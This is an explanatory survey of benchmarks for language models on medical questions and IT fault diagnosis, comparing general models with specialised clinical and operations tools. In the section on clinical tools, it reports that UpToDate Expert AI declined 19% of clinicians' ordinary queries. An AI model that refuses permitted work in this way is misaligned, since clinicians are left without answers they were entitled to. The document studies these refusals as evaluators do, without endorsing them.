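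The classification is approximate. It agreed with the original labels for 81% of test questions, about as often as a medical expert did (79%), but a simple rule based on the number of words reached 72%. Reasoning questions also require knowledge. The mechanic's symptoms suggest pesticide poisoning, and a model that works this out still has to know the antidote. Conversely, if the question was in its training data, a model can answer it from memory.

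If knowledge questions and reasoning questions tested distinct skills, training on one kind should mainly improve scores on that kind. Thapa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train separate models on hard questions of each kind and found almost no such effect. On the reasoning part of the test, the model trained on reasoning questions scored 49.0% and the one trained on knowledge questions scored 48.7%.

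### Changing the question

A test can also keep the required facts the same and make the reasoning harder. Thapa and colleagues started the model's answer with a wrong guess, such as "Hmm, I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect option and an expression of doubt, and had the model continue from there.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 29.3% |
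| MedReason-8B (medical SFT) | 50.4% | 24.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical SFT and RL) | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| o4-mini | 74.4% | 74.3% |

Missing knowledge can't explain these losses, because the questions were the same. MedReason's medical training made it more accurate than its base model in the normal test but easier to mislead, as it was less accurate than the base model after a wrong first guess. This weakness may be fairly superficial, though. When Thapa and colleagues added wrong first guesses to about a quarter of the examples used to fine-tune Llama, the loss shrank from 10.8 points to 2.8.

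In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. A clinical expert confirmed that the new option was the only correct choice in 68 of them. A model that can rule out the other options should still succeed on these questions, even though the usual answer is no longer there to recognise.

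The PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting* lists six models in the study, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These counts may include only the extra errors that the change caused. Either way, DeepSeek, which was trained to reason at length, did much better than the other two.

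However, the new option changes more than the reasoning required. Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis, and one of the remaining options is always more likely than the others. To reject all of them, a model must know more about each disease and decide how unlikely a diagnosis has to be to count as wrong.

More recent models still do better at some stages of a diagnosis than at others. In a 2026 study, also in *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but that the models did poorly at listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. The stages are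 hard to compare because a list of possibilities offers more ways to be wrong than a single diagnosis. Still, a model that recognises a disease from a complete record may be much less useful to a doctor who has only the first few symptoms.

### Testing the fact and the inference in pairs

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, paired each reasoning problem with a direct test of the fact behind it. In one problem, a woman with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin. The model is given a claim that the treatment will help her and must say whether the claim follows from the description, contradicts it or does neither. In the paired test, the model must say whether the dose is unsafe for such a patient.

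Six models tested by Jullien and colleagues, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.8% on factual questions and 25% on reasoning problems. On problems that required combining a drug, dose, diagnosis and schedule, they averaged 4%. The models usually gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, so random mistakes can't explain the low scores. The researchers conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but can't apply it reliably.

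The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In the fact tests, the models are given the relevant fact and only have to judge whether it is true, which is easier than recalling it unprompted. The reasoning scores are also below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, which suggests that the models interpreted the labels differently from the researchers.

In some cases, the models' interpretation may have been better. One type of problem reports patients' results after taking a drug, without a comparison group, and then states that the drug was effective. The researchers label this a contradiction. But they define a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true, and a drug can be effective even if the study doesn't prove it. By that definition, the correct label is "neither", and a model that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong. With only ten examples of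 each of the four problem types, one questionable labelling rule can change the average a great deal.

### Checking the evidence behind a diagnosis

In operations, an agent has to collect the facts itself, so researchers have focused on whether it found the evidence for its answer. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 faults of 57 types in Online Boutique and Train Ticket, and recorded what an engineer would have seen with 12 diagnostic tools. An agent queries these recordings, then chooses the faulty component and type of fault from given lists.

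For each fault, the researchers specified which observations would establish the cause. In one case, a currency service was looking for running copies with the label "production", but its copies lacked that label. The evidence is complete if

M₁ and [M₄ or (M₂ and M₃)]

Here M₁ is the observation that the service has no copies connected to it, M₂ is the label the service uses to select copies, M₃ is the labels on the copies, and M₄ is a configuration file that shows both. An agent that finds only M₁ and M₂ may guess the right cause, but it hasn't confirmed that the labels differ. General knowledge can help with the guess, but the missing evidence has to come from the system itself.

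GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of the Online Boutique faults correctly but completed the evidence for only 39%. The two results overlap in different ways for different models:

| Online Boutique | Correct diagnosis, incomplete evidence | Wrong diagnosis, complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.2% | 21.7% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses lacked complete evidence. Qwen3-14B, by contrast, often found all the evidence it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion. In those cases, better judgement would have helped the smaller model much more than additional evidence.

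Wang and colleagues checked 100 cases in which GPT-5 or one of two other models gave the correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing its source, and in 22 it had guessed among causes that still fitted the evidence. In the other five, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the researchers hadn't anticipated.

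Stopping early can be reasonable, because an error message can be enough for an experienced engineer too. But the list of possible faults makes guessing easier than it would be in practice. In one case, a service's response time rose from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent correctly chose "artificial delay" without opening the source code, which contained a deliberate three-second pause.

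The agent scaffold also affects how much evidence a model collects. With GLM-5.1 on Train Ticket, replacing a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls with Codex raised accuracy from 55% to 67% and the share of cases with complete evidence from 38% to 81%. A low evidence score therefore partly reflects a poor scaffold, and engineers can raise the score without changing the model.

### Tracing how a fault spread

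Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, test whether an agent can explain how a fault led to the symptom. They caused the faults themselves, so they could trace each one forward from its source and verify every step. Across 11 frontier models and 500 faults, the agents named at least one correct source in 76.0% of cases and connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%, but they identified the exact set of sources in only 20.7%. Unsupported answers were therefore a smaller problem than naming too many sources or too few.

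*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) sets a stricter standard for evidence. Its 103 faults have 661 checkpoints. Almost all of the checkpoints require a reading to meet a numerical condition, and on those an agent gets no credit for only naming the right metric.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, used similar paths to find out what a stronger model does better. They ran Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same general research agent on 500 Train Ticket faults. Sonnet named a correct source in 90.0% of cases and Qwen in 79.2%. When they named a correct source, the two models reconstructed the path about equally well, scoring 0.67 and 0.66 for the links between services. An agent would score about the same if it found two links of a three-link path and added one false link.

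The wrong diagnoses are more revealing. The published percentages imply these numbers, and one diagnosis can contain several errors:

| Error | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 wrong diagnoses) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 wrong diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 54 | 13 |
| Didn't check the resources of specific components | 66 | 17 |
| Misread the telemetry, for example by confusing the service making a call with the one receiving it | 64 | 43 |

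The two kinds of missing check were about three-quarters less common with Sonnet, the stronger model, than with Qwen, but misread telemetry was only a third less common. Sonnet also acted on the evidence it had just found in 54.3% of its steps, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. In this comparison, the better general model investigated much more carefully but still often misunderstood what the telemetry meant. Engineers could explain some of those meanings in written rules.

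Lu and colleagues tried something similar by adding instructions and checks aimed at these errors. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points on two other sets of faults, depending on the model, agent and dataset. They tested the additions with Qwen3.5-Plus and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro but not with Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, so how much it would benefit is unknown.

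## General-purpose models against specialised systems

A hospital choosing an AI tool mainly needs to know which product gives better answers today, whatever the reason. In medicine, general models beat two leading clinical tools in one study, but four clinical tools beat the best general models in another. In IT operations, newer general models running in an unchanged agent have tripled the original best score on OpenRCA, but specialised systems built on weaker models have scored even higher.

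### Three general models and two clinical tools

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both products search medical sources and use a language model to answer doctors' questions. The first version of the study compared them with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the final version, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, the researchers switched to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search turned on. They used three tests:

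- 500 exam questions from MedQA.
- 500 items from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations made by OpenAI. A model replies to the last message, and a judge checks the reply against criteria based on physicians' opinions.
- 100 real queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had sent to its secure version of GPT during routine work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

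The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The third comes from the *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies. The researchers added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, to the third test.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' queries (out of 4) |
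|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models came first on all three tests, but not always by much. On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence and 36 fewer than Gemini. The gap was much wider on HealthBench, where the lowest-scoring general model was 14 points ahead of the better clinical tool.

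The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence, although they often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were of one point, and each system's average draws on 300 sets of ratings, so the averages are much more reliable than any single score. All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The differences within each group were not statistically significant.

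The two clinical tools seem to have lost points for different reasons. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1–3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. If each refusal scored the minimum of 1, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.7, as good as the general models' answers. Similarly, when the researchers later analysed comments on low-scoring answers, leaving out refusals, they recorded 20 problems for UpToDate, about as many as for GPT-5.2 (21) and Claude (19). UpToDate may have declined the hardest queries, though, which would make its other answers look better.

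OpenEvidence had 52 recorded problems, the most of any system. Its lowest score was for clarity (2.84), and the researchers suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The comments only partly support this, because 17 of the problems concerned disorganised answers or answers unsuited to the reader, while 27 concerned missing content, including 12 omissions that could affect safety. These counts are rough because comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

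### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench and that another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was the only judge of GPT-5's answers. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduced the influence of any one company, but each of these models was also under test and so helped grade its own answers. The reviewer, still unhappy, wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers agreed to treat HealthBench as supplementary and the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence.

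OpenAI's involvement in HealthBench may explain why GPT-5.2 came first on it, since Gemini did better on the other two tests. It explains the clinical tools' low scores less convincingly, because Google's and Anthropic's models also beat those tools easily.

Both reviewers also raised contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and a general model may have trained on their questions. The researchers replied that nobody had published the NYU queries, and that the systems fell into the same two groups on those queries. This is a good defence of the ranking, but contamination could still have inflated the general models' scores on the public tests. The clinical tools may have benefited too, because they contain language models that could have seen the same questions.

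The other reviewer argued that developers of general models release new versions often, so a comparison on public tests partly measures which model is newest. The researchers made this worse by running the new general models in February 2026 but keeping the clinical tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers from September and November 2025. Only the NYU queries compare all the systems at about the same time.

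The hardest objection to answer is that the researchers did not have the same access to both kinds of system. They used the general models through an API, a programming interface that let them control the settings, but had to type questions into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions or length limits may have affected the answers. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API. When the reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers, they declined because format is part of what a doctor gets from each product.

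That reply makes sense for a comparison of products, but the result for Google's AI Overview makes the access problem look more serious. AI Overview isn't a medical product, yet it scored about the same as the clinical tools and also runs in a browser. All the systems in one group were therefore accessed through an API and all those in the other through a browser, but the groups don't divide as cleanly into general and medical systems.

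The queries may also have favoured the general models, because clinicians had chosen to send them to a GPT chatbot and may take other questions to a medical reference tool. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher, says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

The reviewers also asked about safety, and the researchers found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented facts. With only 100 queries, however, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare but serious errors.

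### Why this doesn't measure specialisation

The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose their base models. In the notation for splitting a gain, the study compares A(m1, e0), a recent general model with little medical engineering, with A(m?, e1), an unknown model with a lot of it. If the unknown model is older or smaller, the medical engineering could be adding many points and the product could still score below the general model. If it is a current frontier model, the engineering may be making it worse, as retrieved medical passages did for GPT-5.4 in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

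Both explanations fit the scores. Choosing between them would require testing OpenEvidence's base model with and without the company's search, instructions and training. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for open medical models such as MedGemma, which they can test against their base models.

The researchers accepted this limit during the review, after a reviewer accused them of oversimplifying the evidence on whether specialisation helps. They removed a sentence predicting that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become artificial, restricted their conclusion to particular tasks, and acknowledged that they couldn't determine why the clinical tools did worse. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports a similar result with the same caution. Most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones,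 but the models also differed in generation and scale, so the result doesn't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

### NOHARM, where clinical tools came first

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. According to a *Nature Medicine* reviewer, a specialised system beat the best general model by a very narrow margin in the study's first version. The 2026 revision focused on 20 recent language models and four widely used clinical tools that search medical literature. All four tools had lower rates of potentially severe errors than the general models.

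In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling that dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the potentially dangerous recommendation to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs.

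To score such answers, the researchers listed 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out an appropriate one is an error of omission. The main score is an F1 that combines two shares:

- precision, the weighted share of the recommended actions that the physicians considered appropriate
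- recall, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer included

Actions with mild, moderate and severe consequences have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has one appropriate action of each kind, for a total weight of 33. An answer that includes only the highest-weighted action has a recall of 24/33, or 73%, while an answer that includes only the other two has a recall of 9/33, or 27%.

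Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 variants of the cases with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness. Every system did worse on these, but the clinical tools' scores fell less.

A language model matched each answer to the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Any bias it had towards general models would have worked against the clinical tools, so such a bias can't explain why the clinical tools did better.

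Wu and colleagues used the clinical tools through APIs and also tried various clinical products by hand. Every product they tested both ways scored lower by hand, which helps explain why their results disagree with those of Vishwanath and colleagues. The tests took place on different dates, so the products may have changed in between, but the result suggests that using websites put OpenEvidence and UpToDate at a disadvantage.

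A prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models' answers but made the clinical tools' answers worse, probably because the tools' makers had already written suitable instructions. Part of a clinical tool's advantage may therefore be a good prompt, which a hospital could write itself. But the four clinical tools still beat the top four general models with every prompt, so prompting doesn't explain the whole advantage.

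| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical tools | Two, through websites | Four, through APIs |
| Main test | 100 queries that clinicians sent to a GPT chatbot | 100 cases that doctors sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants |
| Judges | 12 clinicians | A language model, using physicians' ratings of each action |
| Basis of the score | Correctness, completeness, safety and clarity | Including important actions and avoiding harmful ones |
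| Better group | General models | Clinical tools |

The difference in scoring probably matters as well. NOHARM rewards an answer for listing every important step, and the judge often counts a step as missing if the answer only implies it. A thorough but badly organised answer could score well on NOHARM but lose points for clarity with the NYU clinicians. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because those clinicians also criticised OpenEvidence for leaving things out.

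NOHARM has its own selection problem. Testing a clinical tool fully required API access, and companies that expected their products to do well may have been more willing to grant it. Like the *Nature Medicine* study, NOHARM compares whole products, so it can't separate the effect of the engineering from that of the base model. Both studies cover treatment and other advice as well as diagnosis.

Wu and colleagues checked for contamination by publishing 30% of the benchmark and keeping the rest private. They deliberately contaminated two models, giving Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases and answers in its prompt and fine-tuning a small MedGemma model on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed this pattern, so training on the public cases is unlikely to have affected the ranking.

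### The companies' response

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper by Vishwanath and colleagues. According to Spichak, the company alleged that the researchers had asked it for an API to power their own medical AI, that it had refused, and that they had hidden this conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required.

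The company also criticised the use of MedQA and HealthBench, citing contamination. That objection doesn't apply to the NYU queries. Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, neither of whom took part in the study, considered those queries its most compelling part. Ghassemi added that general models might have an advantage with human raters because they write more fluently.

UpToDate's makers objected that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce the result, and that the study lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers. The objection about reproducibility is partly fair, because the researchers published their scoring criteria and some sample queries but not the full set. Publishing all the queries would have made the test easier to check, but it would also have made them more likely to end up in models' training data.

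A later study found that OpenEvidence beat general models. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the study's data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers, so this result also needs independent confirmation. NOHARM's result is less open to suspicion of bias because three of its researchers report work for Google or Google DeepMind, whose general models lost to the clinical tools. However, one of the three also consults for a medical software company.

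On this evidence, neither general-purpose nor specialised products are clearly better for medical questions in general. The result seems to depend on how researchers access the product, what they ask and how much their scoring rewards completeness. None of these studies measured patient outcomes.

### Progress on OpenRCA in an unchanged agent

OpenRCA shows general models' progress more clearly, because several teams have run different models in its original agent. When Xu and colleagues released the test in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 11.34%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 34.9% in the same agent, averaged over three runs. The table adds Gao and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3 and Gopal and Krishnan's for GPT-5.2. For these two models and RCAFlow, the last column combines the published scores for the test's three systems.

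| Model and system | Bank | Online market | Telecom | All 335 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, original agent | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original agent | – | – | – | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original agent | 20.3% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2, original agent | 27.9% | 14.2% | 29.4% | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original agent | 33.8% | 23.4% | 18.3% | 26.9% |
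| Claude Opus 4.6, original agent | 37.3% | 33.6% | 32.7% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, RCAFlow | 40.4% | 34.5% | 47.1% | 38.8% |

Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Claude Opus 4.6 in the original agent raises the score by 28.6 points. Keeping DeepSeek-V3 and replacing the agent with RCAFlow, the system built around written workflows, raises it by 32.5 points. At the bank and the online market, changing the model raises the score almost as much as changing the agent. At the telecom company, changing the model raises it by 14 points less than changing the agent, a difference of about seven of the 51 failures.

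There is no result for Claude Opus 4.6 in RCAFlow. If the gains from the model and the engineering simply added up, this combination would score about 67%. If it scored about 40%, the model and the engineering would be almost complete substitutes. EviRCA's result is a reason to expect some overlap. EviRCA gives the model carefully prepared evidence, and it scored 43.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only five points above RCAFlow with the much older DeepSeek-V3. But the two systems use different engineering, so this comparison is only suggestive.

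The original agent comes with diagnostic rules, so Anthropic's figures measure how much a better model adds to existing domain engineering, not how well general models do without any.

Contamination is possible here too, because Xu and colleagues published OpenRCA in January 2025 and Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on public internet data up to May 2025. Anthropic filters test material out of its training data but acknowledges that the process is imperfect. It also describes OpenRCA as a simplified test that requires little reasoning about long chains of services. Opus 4.6 still got nothing right in 136 of the 335 failures, solved 82 in part and solved 117 completely.

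### Why a newer Claude scored only 10.5%

Claude Opus 5 solved 10.5% of the incidents in the test by Lee and colleagues, less than a third of Opus 4.6's score in the original agent. Opus 5 did worse because it could read only a fixed prompt, while Opus 4.6 could write code to search all the telemetry. The gap does not reflect a weaker model, since Anthropic describes Opus 5 as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8, which was newer than Opus 4.6.

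The fixed prompt listed anomalies without indicating which ones also occurred in normal operation, and even perfect reasoning couldn't recover that information from the list alone. The agent lets a strong model prepare its own input. With access to the full data, the model can calculate the normal range over a whole day and discard the false alarms.

An older model gained less from the same freedom:

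| Model | Fixed prompt | Original agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.3–7.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.9–5.4% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (prompt) and Opus 4.6 (agent) | 10.5% | 34.9% |

The agent lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score, added six to seven points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and is associated with a difference of 24 points for the recent Claude models. This suggests that better models gain more from access to the data. Opus 5 would probably do better than Opus 4.6 in the agent, in which case the 24-point difference understates the effect. However, the two fixed-prompt tests used different prompts and perhaps different incidents. The pattern is also weaker as a ratio, since the agent's score was two to three times the fixed-prompt score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and just over three times for the recent models.

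Opus 5's low score is also some evidence against contamination. If recent Claude models had memorised OpenRCA's answers, Opus 5 should have reproduced more of them from a fixed prompt.

### ITBench-AA

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests every model in the same general-purpose agent, whereas OpenRCA's agent was designed for diagnosis. Each of its 59 tasks is a snapshot of a failure in a system that runs on Kubernetes, software for managing applications across many machines. The snapshot contains alerts, logs, metrics, traces and a map of the system. Models have up to 100 turns to examine the files, and they attempt each task three times. Artificial Analysis and IBM kept 19 of the tasks private to reduce the chance that models would be trained on them.

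In one public task, customers of a demonstration shop see errors. The alerts show when the problem began, and the traces and logs narrow it down to traffic reaching the frontend. The configuration files contain the correct answer, a network rule that blocks all of the frontend's ports.

A model scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct, so listing one true cause and one false one scores 50%.

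When the test launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. A leading general model without system-specific engineering therefore still earned less than half of the available credit then. These scores predate Claude Opus 5 and later models, so they probably no longer represent the frontier.

Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that keep searching tend to add symptoms, or the software that caused the fault, to their answers. The second error is partly a product of the test, because its makers injected some faults with a tool called Chaos Mesh. A model loses points for listing that tool as a cause, although it did start the failure. This error would matter less in real systems, which would rarely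 contain such a tool.

Price predicted performance just as poorly. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, scored 37% at $0.14 per task, compared with $2.23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $5.38 for Claude Opus 4.7. On ITBench-AA, Gemini had the lowest score of the eight models in the launch announcement, although it came first on MedQA and on the NYU clinicians' queries. Doing well on medical questions evidently doesn't guarantee success at investigating a computer failure, where a model must also decide what to look at, when to stop and what to leave out.

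### Errors that a better model may not fix

If weak and strong models make the same mistake in the same agent, replacing the model probably won't fix it. The cause could be part of the agent, such as a tool that returns ambiguous data, or a weakness that current language models share. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the agent while keeping the model the same.

Wang and colleagues examined failed investigations by models of different strengths in Cloud-OpsBench and describe four recurring kinds of problem:

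- The agent doesn't base its conclusion on the evidence.
- It keeps following a line of investigation after the evidence has weakened it. For instance, it confirms that the connection between services is normal but never checks the gateway or the configuration.
- It confuses closely related faults, such as a wrong name for a software image and a failure to find the server that stores the image.
- It has trouble using its tools or interpreting their output.

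The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the range of failures, so the list doesn't show how common each problem is or whether stronger models have it less often. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the stronger model skipped far fewer checks but still often misread the telemetry.

Better models therefore seem likely to reduce incomplete searches faster than they reduce misread telemetry, which may need a different remedy, such as clearer labels in the tools' output.

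## Transfer to other systems, tasks and domains

Clearer labels in one agent's tools may not improve diagnosis on another computer system, let alone in a hospital. Testing how far a gain transfers is one of the few ways to tell whether a model has learned to reason better or has only learned its subject.

### Three distances

The shortest distance is to new cases of the same kind, such as OpsLLM's unseen faults in the shop that supplied its training data. A longer one is to another computer system or clinical task, such as using rules mined from one deployment on a second. The longest is to an unrelated field, as when researchers tried R1-distilled models, trained mainly on mathematics and code, in medicine. The two explanations predict different results:

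| Distance | If the model learned its subject | If it learned to reason better |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of the same kind | Large gain | Gain |
| Another system or clinical task | Gain where the two share facts, fault types or answer formats | Gain |
| Unrelated field | No gain, or a loss | Gain |

Domain engineering and better general reasoning would both raise scores on new cases of the same kind, so higher scores there can't show that general reasoning has improved. The model may instead recognise similar cases, or it may have learned how the examiners want it to answer. A test in an unrelated field is more informative, but a model that reasons better may still fail it for lack of facts, and a model's score may rise only because a scoring program can now read its answers.

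### New exam questions of a familiar kind

Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *M-QALM*, fine-tuned small, now long-outdated models on six sets of medical multiple-choice questions and tested them on those and ten other sets. Going by the published scores, Llama 2 7B gained an average of 10 points on the six sets used for fine-tuning and 11 on the other ten.

Six of the new sets came from MMLU, whose exam-style questions are much like the training data, and the average gain on them was 17 points. The other four, which include reading passages and a specialist eye exam, are less similar to the training data, and the average gain on them was only two points. Those four have between 30 and 92 questions each, so the two-point figure is imprecise.

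In three of the unseen sets, near-duplicates of training questions explain less than a tenth of the model's net gain of 74 correct answers, unless the researchers' search missed many. The researchers attribute about 60% of the improvement on unseen sets to similar questions in the training data. That figure apparently comes from their appendix, which reports 12 questions in these three sets that the model got right only after training and that resembled a training question. Seven of the 12 (58%) were near-duplicates with the same answer.

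The rest of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Another model, MPT-7B, rose from 27.6%, no better than guessing, to 53.2%, and it probably had to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. Training Llama 2 on free-text medical answers instead lowered its average multiple-choice accuracy from 42.9% to 31.4%. If the training had mainly taught medicine or reasoning, some benefit should have carried over from one format to the other.

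### Causal knowledge for many cloud systems

Knowledge about computer failures should carry over more easily if it refers to types of component instead of individual servers. A slow database delays the services that call it, whether those services take orders or send notifications. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRCA*, built a reusable collection of such causal links:

1. Engineers defined 17 types of component, such as a microservice or a MySQL database, and the ways they connect.
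2. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed causal links between the components' metrics.
3. Another language model extracted links from 563 incident reports at the telecom company China Unicom, and a statistical program looked for links in 614 public fault cases.
4. During a failure, a program applies the links to the components that show anomalies, drops those that the current data don't support, and ranks the possible sources.

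Each link has a belief score b, which depends on the evidence for it:

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = Σ λ × e^(−0.005t)

Here t is the age of a piece of evidence in days, and λ is 0.5 for an incident report and 0.05 for a statistical finding. A link with no evidence has a score of 0.5. Old evidence counts for less because systems change, so four new reports raise the score to 0.88, but four 200-day-old reports raise it only to 0.68.

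MetaRCA uses no language model during live diagnosis, which took about a second per failure at China Unicom. It ranked the right service first in 66% of 59 failures there, compared with 38% for CIRCA, the best of the existing methods tested. MetaRCA put the right service in its top three in 88% of those failures and in 88–90% of faults in three demonstration applications.

The full system already had some information related to these systems. The public fault cases included 375 from the same three applications, and the incident reports came from the company that supplied the 59 failures. A version without evidence from past failures gives a cleaner test of transfer. It put the right service in the top three in 79% of the China Unicom failures and 80% of those in Train Ticket, compared with 88% for the full system on both. The system therefore kept most of its performance using only Gemini's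 general knowledge, the engineers' list of types and the live data.

Past failures mattered more in Gopal and Krishnan's experiment, where rules written from only the names of faults and metrics solved few additional cases. That task required complete answers, whereas naming three suspect services leaves more room for error. MetaRCA's results fit this explanation. At China Unicom, past evidence added 12 points when the system had to name both the service and the faulty metric, but 9 points when it had to name only the service.

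### When the average winner loses

A company choosing a diagnostic method cares about its own system, but rankings usually average over several. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, a later version of their audit of pooled rankings, ran 16 methods on 11 systems. The methods are statistical and causal programs, not language models. Two comparisons show the problem, with differences in percentage points:

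| Comparison | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket | Average lead | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO over CIRCA | +6.4 | +14.4 | +23.2 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| RCD over CausalRCA | −7.5 | +21.3 | −4.8 | 3.0 | 15.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the three differences. RCD is better on average, but a company running a system like Online Boutique or Train Ticket would do better with CausalRCA.

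Among published methods, 14 of the 15 leads that exceeded their spread held on every system, while six of the eight that did not exceed it reversed on at least one. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because with only three or four systems in each comparison, a lead can hardly exceed its spread if one system strongly reverses it.

The rule is also less useful for predicting results on a new system. Hu and colleagues ranked the methods with one system left out, then compared each pair of neighbours in the ranking on that system. The higher-ranked method did worse in eight of 36 comparisons. Four of those eight were among the 19 pairs whose lead exceeded its spread on the remaining systems, and four were among the other 17, so comparing lead with spread did not identify which pairs would reverse.

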